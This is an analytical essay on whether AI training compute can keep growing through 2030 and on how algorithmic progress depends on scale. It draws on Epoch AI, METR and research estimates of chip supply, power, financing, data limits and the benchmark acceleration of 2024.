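AI laboratories can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows, as long as other users hold chips that the laboratories could take over. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of compute use at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. The total could be wrong by a wide margin, since the interval for Google DeepMind alone runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The rest went to other companies and other uses, such as choosing what to show people on social media.

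Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 15–20% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In the essay's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the total would use about 80% within five years if both growth rates continued. If chip sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, growth in the world's total will slow towards that rate, and the companies will reach the limit of the world's supply sooner.

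| Laboratories | Share at end of 2025 | Their growth | World growth | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 2.9 |
| All five | 38% | 4× | 3× | 2.6 |
| All five | 38% | 4× | 2.5× | 1.6 |

On these assumptions, the laboratories would reach 80% between the summer of 2027 and late 2030. The rows for all five laboratories are less certain, because they depend on the assumption that the others grow as fast as OpenAI. Once the laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world total.

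Even then, a laboratory could give a larger share of its own compute to training. Besides the final training run, it needs compute for research, such as trial runs and models it never releases, and for inference, which means running finished models for users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development, including training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute. The figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

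If OpenAI's proportion was similar in 2025, final training runs used about 5% of all its compute. The compute for these runs could then grow fivefold a year while the total grew only 2.5-fold, doubling their share each year to 40% after three years. But this would leave a smaller share for paying customers and for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

Customers already want more tokens than the industry can easily supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, but the price of renting AI chips did rise by about 30% in early 2026. Serving customers takes chips that could be used for training, but it also brings in revenue to buy more of them.

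### Longer training runs

A third of past growth came from longer runs, and this source could run out soon. A developer with a fixed release date has to choose between starting early, to train for longer, and waiting for better chips and algorithms. If those improvements raise the value of each operation at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on a fixed date produces effective compute proportional to:

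L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training runs keep getting 1.4× longer each year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

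Lengthening a training run adds little effective compute as the run nears the limit. On the same assumptions, a six-month run yields about 94% as much as one of 8.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the best length, which falls to 5.7 months with the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated.

Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but those chips would have to come from the same limited supply.

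### Construction and power

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute added about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. A company could rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands of them took about half a year. A data centre costing several billion dollars took one to two years to build, and a new factory for the most advanced chips would take four to five.

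Investors are also likely to wait for results at one scale before paying for the next. The essay therefore predicted that growth in laboratories' compute would soon slow, and that a laboratory would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030. Growth has not slowed so far. The essay put growth in OpenAI's spending on compute at about 2.2× a year, but OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The longest delays, for new chip factories, would matter only at a larger scale.

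Plans for individual data centres suggest that growth will slow. The record for computing power at one site has grown about 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, now holds it with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million, which implies growth of about 2.2× a year until then. Data centres take about two years to build, so few projects that have not yet started could beat Hyperion by that date, although xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, so a run need not be limited to the capacity of the largest site.

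Each of these sites needs as much electricity as a city. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expected to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12 by the end of that year, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2025, down from threefold a year over the previous two years. Computing power grows faster than electrical capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt.

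According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State. Large American power plants have usually taken two to six years to build, so sites with an existing grid connection are valuable. The timing of power matters as much as the quantity, since a company that cannot connect a site this year may be able to in three years.

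### Money

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Until recently, the five companies that do most of the building (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) could pay for it with cash from their existing businesses. Using the companies' quarterly accounts, Epoch AI found that their capital spending grew by about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year. On those trends, their combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. All five were still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life.

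The five companies increasingly rely on borrowing, share sales and leases, according to FactSet (2026). Amazon's cash flow after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

Anthropic's expansion shows how much risk lenders will accept. The company announced a $50 billion expansion programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's expansion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that sum if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without a guarantee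 pays 8.5%.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The terms of the debt support this, since investors lent billions to a fast-growing but unproven borrower at rates that were far from prohibitive. But the arrangement is more fragile than it looks, because its guarantors, Broadcom and Google (which backs the data centre leases), both profit from the expansion. A fall in demand for AI would hurt them and the borrower at the same time.

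The money becomes much harder to raise once laboratories have taken over most of the existing supply. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would then need to increase spending about 2.7-fold each year (4 / 1.49). Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 6% of the world economy. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically by then.

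In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, financial analysts expect spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay almost flat until 2030. If spending stayed flat, the computing power sold each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, or about 1.5-fold a year. But analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

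### Human text and what replaces it

If developers increase data and model size in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, developers therefore need about 2.2 times as much text each year, and the amount people write does not grow that fast.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate was adjusted for text quality and for training on the same text more than once. The paper projected that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

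Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough idea of the compute involved. With N = D/20, the formula C = 6ND becomes:

C = 0.3 × D²

For 300 trillion tokens, this gives 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 54 times as much as Grok 4. With fivefold growth a year from July 2025, a training run would reach that size around the start of 2028. The date would be 2026 with the low estimate of the stock and 2029 with the high one. Compute rises with the square of the amount of text, so ten times as much text supports a hundred times as much compute. Many developers train smaller models on more tokens than this calculation assumes, to make them cheaper to run, and so would run out of text sooner.

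Running out of human-written text would limit one stage of training. Developers already spend part of their research compute on synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training. Some also collect the outputs of rivals' models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. RL needs even less human writing, but it needs many tasks whose results can be graded reliably, and these are easiest to make in mathematics and programming. A shortage of text therefore matters more for skills that are hard to grade automatically.

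The change also makes compute figures harder to interpret. During RL, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses a chip's arithmetic capacity less fully than text prediction does. The same chips therefore perform fewer operations in the same time. As RL takes up more of the budget, growth in training compute measured in FLOP can slow even if developers use as much hardware as before.

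### Prospects to 2030

Growth in chip supply slowed sharply after 2023 but has not clearly slowed further since. The leading laboratories' spending on compute is still growing faster than chip supply. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

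Forecasts differ, even within Epoch AI. On its dashboard, the trends in training compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030. In its May essay on laboratories' share of compute, Epoch AI argues that fourfold growth cannot last more than a few years without an economic transformation, although it sees no reason to expect progress to stall in 2029. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 Epoch AI study, examined power, chips, data and the time chips need to exchange information. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits.

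The difference between these views is large in FLOP. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, simple assumptions about growth give the following sizes for the largest training run in January 2030:

| Growth in training compute | Multiple of Grok 4 | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year throughout | 1,400 | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| 5× until the end of 2027, then 2.5× | 350 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 5× until the end of 2027, then 1.5× | 120 | 6 × 10²⁸ |
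| 2.5× a year throughout | 60 | 3 × 10²⁸ |

In the second row, growth in training compute slows to the current growth rate of chip sales, and the result still comes close to the 2024 estimate of what is feasible. The third row corresponds to flat capital spending after 2027. In the last row, training compute grows no faster than chip sales from Grok 4 onward. The largest run in 2030 would still use about 60 times as much compute as Grok 4, a level that fivefold annual growth would reach about two years earlier.

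## Experiments on algorithmic progress and its dependence on scale

If training compute grows more slowly, better training methods could offset some of the slowdown. How much they could offset depends on how fast methods have improved so far and whether they would have improved as fast if training runs had stayed the same size.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance. For example, if the new method reaches the same loss as the old one with half as many operations, the gain is 2.

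Experimenters measure the gain from an algorithmic improvement by training the same model with and without it, a procedure called ablation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model of 3.6 million parameters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained one version with rotary encoding, which represents each token's position in the text, and another with an older encoding. They tried several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) so that a poor setting would not distort the comparison. The version with the older encoding needed 1.44 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, so the gain was 1.44. A better rule for adjusting the parameters gave a gain of 1.67, while the choice of learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

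Multiplying the gains measured for each component separately overstates progress. When the team restored the older versions of four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, whereas the separate results implied a factor of 3.55. The team suggests that modern components work well together, so replacing only one reduces efficiency by more than that component contributes.

### Estimates from published models

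Ablations cover only the methods that someone chooses to test. An alternative is to estimate from published results how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) does this using more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It estimates that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a gain of 2.8× a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period, although growth in compute contributed more to the models' improvement.

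This calculation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the effect of one can be wrongly attributed to the other. According to an informal 2026 review by Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

In their later study of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues used a different formula:

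c = k × ln F + b

Here c is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of its methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

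Small errors in k change this result a lot. If compute adds less to capability than the researchers think, better methods must account for more of the improvement. The estimate was 5× a year using the first Llama family, 4× using Llama 2 and 20× using Llama 3.1. Together, their confidence intervals run from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to each model's compute, release period and developer. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.4× a year. They estimate that frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold and accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance.

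The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the figure implies about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period. That is eight times the estimate for Grok 4. But even if compute grew only 500-fold, by their measure it would still have raised scores about three times as much as shared progress did, on a log-odds scale.

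### Gains that grow with compute

A method is scale-independent if its compute-equivalent gain is the same in small and large training runs; otherwise it is scale-dependent. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes an early attempt to sort methods into these groups, in which a team at the University of Chicago's XLab tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three methods that the team classed as scale-independent gave a combined gain of about 3.5×, though one of them, FlashAttention, mainly saves time and doesn't change the number of operations. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no training gain at this size.

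The team used earlier literature to estimate a 10–50× gain in large runs from the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all current language models use. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances may account for about 99% of the total gain over the years. But the team trained models of only one size, so the classification of advances as compute-dependent relies heavily on published results.

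Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of scale directly by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Both kinds of model ranged from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. After they subtracted 1.9 from the loss to account for the unpredictability of the text, the remaining loss fell as C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training compute.

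The difference in exponents makes the Transformer's advantage grow with compute. When a Transformer's compute increases tenfold, an LSTM's must increase by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match it, so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. In the team's results, the advantage rose from 7.9× at a remaining loss of 3.4 to 29× at 2.5. Improvements to Transformers after 2017 hardly changed the exponent.

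The other scale-dependent gain came from Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to divide compute more evenly between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's formula for loss to calculate how much compute a developer would save by following this advice instead of Kaplan and colleagues'. The gain is about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and more than 40× at 10²⁵ FLOP. A single discovery can therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress as training runs grow.

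At the compute level they use for 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's estimates combine as follows:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better division of compute) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20×.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation over at least four orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. But in every version the team tried, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain.

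The team may also have understated how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. It counted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, as a fixed gain of 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies, which found gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain rises with compute rather than staying fixed.

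### Better data

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argued that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because most of the improvement comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea with seven model recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

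At the largest size, newer data gave a 12× gain over the six years, and newer model recipes gave 3.7×. Together they gave about 15×, or 1.57× a year. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains implied, since multiplying them gives 44×.

The newer collections contain far more text, and it is better filtered. Filtering may help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model may have to train on the same text many times. Most of the improvement Patel and Han measured came from better selection of existing web pages, and the gains from selection alone are limited. They did not test synthetic data, which could add to the supply of training text.

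Model research can also have benefits that these gains don't include. Many changes prevent training from becoming unstable or running out of memory as models grow. They save little compute in a small run, but a large run might fail without them.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies measure different things, and some of the disagreement disappears once their methods are taken into account.

| Source | What it compares | Gain a year |
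|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction by published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scores of frontier models | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, shared progress only | About 3.4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected methods, with compute growing as it did | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, at small fixed compute | 1.57× |
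| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

Whether algorithms appear to improve each year can depend on the baseline architecture. Measured against LSTMs, mixture-of-experts Transformers appear to become 63% more efficient each year as training runs grow. But Gundlach and colleagues found a fixed gain of 2× for the same models over ordinary Transformers, which implies no yearly progress.

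Statistical studies also have to separate the effects of compute and methods using few reliable figures. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that extending this rate over a year would give an absurd gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

Higher estimates of algorithmic progress usually include some training after the text-prediction stage. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning training improved results on some benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have, but the effect of one change is weak evidence about a yearly rate. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for this later training, so nobody has a reliable rate for it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order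 of magnitude. The range of 2–6× a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is based on a 2024 study and leaves out much of this uncertainty.

Another complication is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took about 3% as much compute to train, excluding the compute used to train the teacher. A laboratory can therefore reproduce an existing capability with little compute without having reduced the compute needed to reach it for the first time.

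Distillation also helps explain why the price of a given benchmark score falls so fast. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the smallest training run able to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, shrank 50-fold. If parameters and training tokens shrank by the same factor, the model would have about a seventh as many parameters (1/√50) and cost about a seventh as much per token to run.

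Cheaper chips also lower the price of reaching a given score, even without any progress in methods. If that price falls tenfold in a year while chip performance per dollar rises 1.5-fold, the remaining 6.7-fold drop has to come from smaller models, more efficient software and thinner profit margins. A fall in price is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the best models are improving.

### What happens when compute slows

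Scale-dependent gains make growth in compute more important than a simple split suggests. Suppose again that training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by another 3×. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute. If half of the algorithmic gain appears only because training runs are growing, 80% of the total growth depends on more compute. If 88% of the gain does, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the total rises to 95%. The algorithms still mattered, since LSTMs would have gained much less from the same compute.

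The same assumptions show how a slowdown in compute affects algorithmic progress. Let s be the share of the algorithmic gain that depends on scale and g the yearly growth factor for compute. The yearly algorithmic gain is then:

3^(1 − s + s × ln g / ln 5)

| Share that depends on scale | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
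| Half | 3.0× | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| 88% | 3.0× | 2.0× | 1.1× |

In the last row, halving the growth factor for compute cuts the algorithmic gain to about 2× a year, and holding compute fixed stops almost all algorithmic progress, even if researchers work just as hard and make the same discoveries. In the first row, algorithmic progress continues at its old rate regardless of compute growth.

Forethought compared these possibilities using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. That is close to the table's middle row, but most of the 155-fold gain came from the one-time switch to Transformers, and progress afterward would have been much slower.

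Larger training runs also make scale-dependent methods easier to discover. A method that barely beats a well-tuned rival in a small run may beat it by a wide margin in a large one. But past experience may make progress at fixed compute look harder than it would be, because researchers have had good reason to look for methods that work in ever larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they might find more efficient small-scale methods.

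Several results show substantial progress without larger training runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, and Epoch AI uses comparisons like this to estimate that methods improved 2–5× a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. Patel and Han's 15-fold gain also came at fixed compute.

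These results don't fully represent a world with fixed compute. Small models can learn from text written by much larger ones, and training time can fall because software uses chips more efficiently, even if the number of operations stays the same. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the 1.1× a year in the table's last row. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods.

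The evidence fairly strongly favors scale dependence for changes in model design up to 2023, but for all training today it only weakly favors a mixture of scale-dependent and scale-independent progress. Gains from reinforcement learning may well depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, but no one has measured how these gains change with compute. The most reasonable guess is therefore the middle row, in which slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, but even fixed compute would not stop it.

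## Benchmark records and the speed-up of 2024

In several series of benchmark scores, the pace of AI improvement roughly doubled during 2024. These scores record actual growth in capability, whereas evidence about compute and training methods can suggest how much growth to expect.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough examination of this change. It uses four measures of capability. Two are the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon, which is plotted on a logarithmic scale so that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. The other two are indexes that Epoch AI built with much the same statistical method as the ECI, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that require a model to write working code.

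Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series, from a constant pace to a "singularity":

| Curve | Capability at time t | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Split by model type | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with at most one break | One line, or two with a break where the data suggest | Can change once |
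| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always fit past scores at least as well as a straight line, even if the pace never changed. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the earliest part of a series (up to June 2024 for the ECI) and measured the error of its predictions for later models. It then repeated this, adding one observation at a time, until the end of the series. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

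Epoch AI repeated the comparison with observations left out to check that no single model decided the ranking. It also prepared the data in four ways, and the conclusions held in all of them. One version kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another filled in the gaps between record-setting models so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

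Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

Several of the curves with a steadily rising pace did almost as well on individual measures. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the pace rose, but weak evidence on whether it rose once or was still rising. The split also relies on hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models.

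### When the pace changed

Epoch AI has published two other estimates for the ECI, and they seem to disagree about both the speeds and the date.

| | One line with a bend | Separate lines by model type |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Earlier or non-reasoning pace | 8.3 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Later or reasoning pace | 15.5 points a year | 14 points a year |
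| Date of change | 8 April 2024 | September 2024, by definition |

To fit the bent line, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new record and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The whole interval falls before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so, taken literally, the speed-up began before the release of the models that supposedly caused it.

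Much of this puzzle comes from the method, which requires the two segments to meet. If progress jumps and then continues at a faster pace, a line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before the jump to reach the new level. The separate lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 show the size of this effect. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A bent line fitted to the same models would therefore tend to bend months too early, even if the whole change had happened in September 2024.

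A dating problem may have added to this. The data behind the bent line give Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date of May 2024. The later data list two versions of the model, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. The earlier analysis seems to have paired the September version's score with the May date, which would place about five points of progress four months early.

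Some of the early movement was probably real, though. In the later data, the best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release, then by 3.5 points between February and June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model did not use reasoning training, yet it had a time horizon of 19 minutes on METR's first task suite, compared with 7 minutes for the GPT-4 Turbo version that OpenAI released in April.

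The difference between 8.3 and 6 points a year is easier to explain, because the two lines cover different periods. The bent line starts in 2021 and includes the steep rise that led up to GPT-4. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it includes models released after the supposed break.

Neither analysis proves that reasoning training caused the change. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so dividing models by type is almost the same as dividing them by date. Developers began to use more RL, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months, according to Epoch AI's April report, so the benchmarks cannot separate their effects.

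### Time horizons

METR's series, which measures time horizons, shows a similar change. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, with signs of faster growth since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurement after expanding the task suite from 170 tasks to 228.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
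|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, and about sevenfold if they double every 131 days. The overall figure is the same for both suites partly because METR reused its earlier results for the oldest models.

Changing the task suite alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Growth was faster after 2024 on both suites, but the speeds differ, and the 89-day figure is based on few models. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the time-horizon series and found a 40% increase in October 2024, smaller than the increase on the ECI.

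The measurements become much less useful as models approach the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The longest takes about 30 hours, according to Todd. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added this warning in May 2026 along with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

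Errors in the human times can also make the estimates too high or too low. METR (2026) suggested in a March note that correcting for random error might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would be more serious because it could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

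The task suite's ceiling matters little for the speed-up of 2024, because OpenAI's o1, released that December, had a horizon of 39 minutes, and METR had plenty of tasks around that length. The ceiling matters far more for claims about 2026.

### Why AI research by AI is an unlikely cause

The timing makes 2024 the clearest known case of AI progress exceeding its trend without a feedback loop. While OpenAI was developing its first reasoning models, the best available assistants included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They could complete lines of code, answer questions and write training examples, but their time horizons were only seven to nine minutes, meaning they failed about half the time on software tasks that took a skilled person that long. By Cotra's estimate, AI would have to make researchers at least four times as fast to double the pace of progress, and it is hard to see how these models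 could have done so.

Reinforcement learning resembles self-improvement in that the model learns from its own attempts. But people invented the method, chose the tasks and decided how to grade them.

A surge in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up well either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, the top-scoring model when it came out in August 2025, took 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, one to ten times as much as GPT-4. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have increased almost 50-fold in the 29 months between the two releases. Yet the best ECI score rose from 126 to 150 in that time, mostly after the middle of 2024. xAI's Grok 4, which used far more compute, scored about three points lower than GPT-5.

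For the models that led the index, capability improved faster while training compute grew more slowly than usual. This is close to the situation in which people doubt progress could continue. Compute still mattered, since reasoning models use more of it to answer each question and OpenAI needed a lot of it for experiments. But the gain came more from using compute differently than from putting much more of it into a single training run.

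If the non-reasoning trend had continued, the best score in August 2025 would have been about 138. GPT-5 scored nearly 12 points higher, a lead of almost two years at the old pace. Measured against the older, faster slope of 8.3 points a year, the lead is a little over one year. Either way, most of the lead built up before October 2025. According to METR, Anthropic's progress was twice as fast as before in the twelve months starting that month.

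### How general the speed-up was

Developers have put special effort into mathematics and programming, and the series that sped up are concentrated in those subjects. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

WeirdML V2 does not clearly confirm this, because it is also a programming test and its solutions are scored automatically. It differs from other programming tests in allowing models only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that recent RL training has not focused on. If this difference explains the result, the speed-up applied mainly to the kinds of programming that developers trained models to do. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so a moderate acceleration could easily have gone unnoticed.

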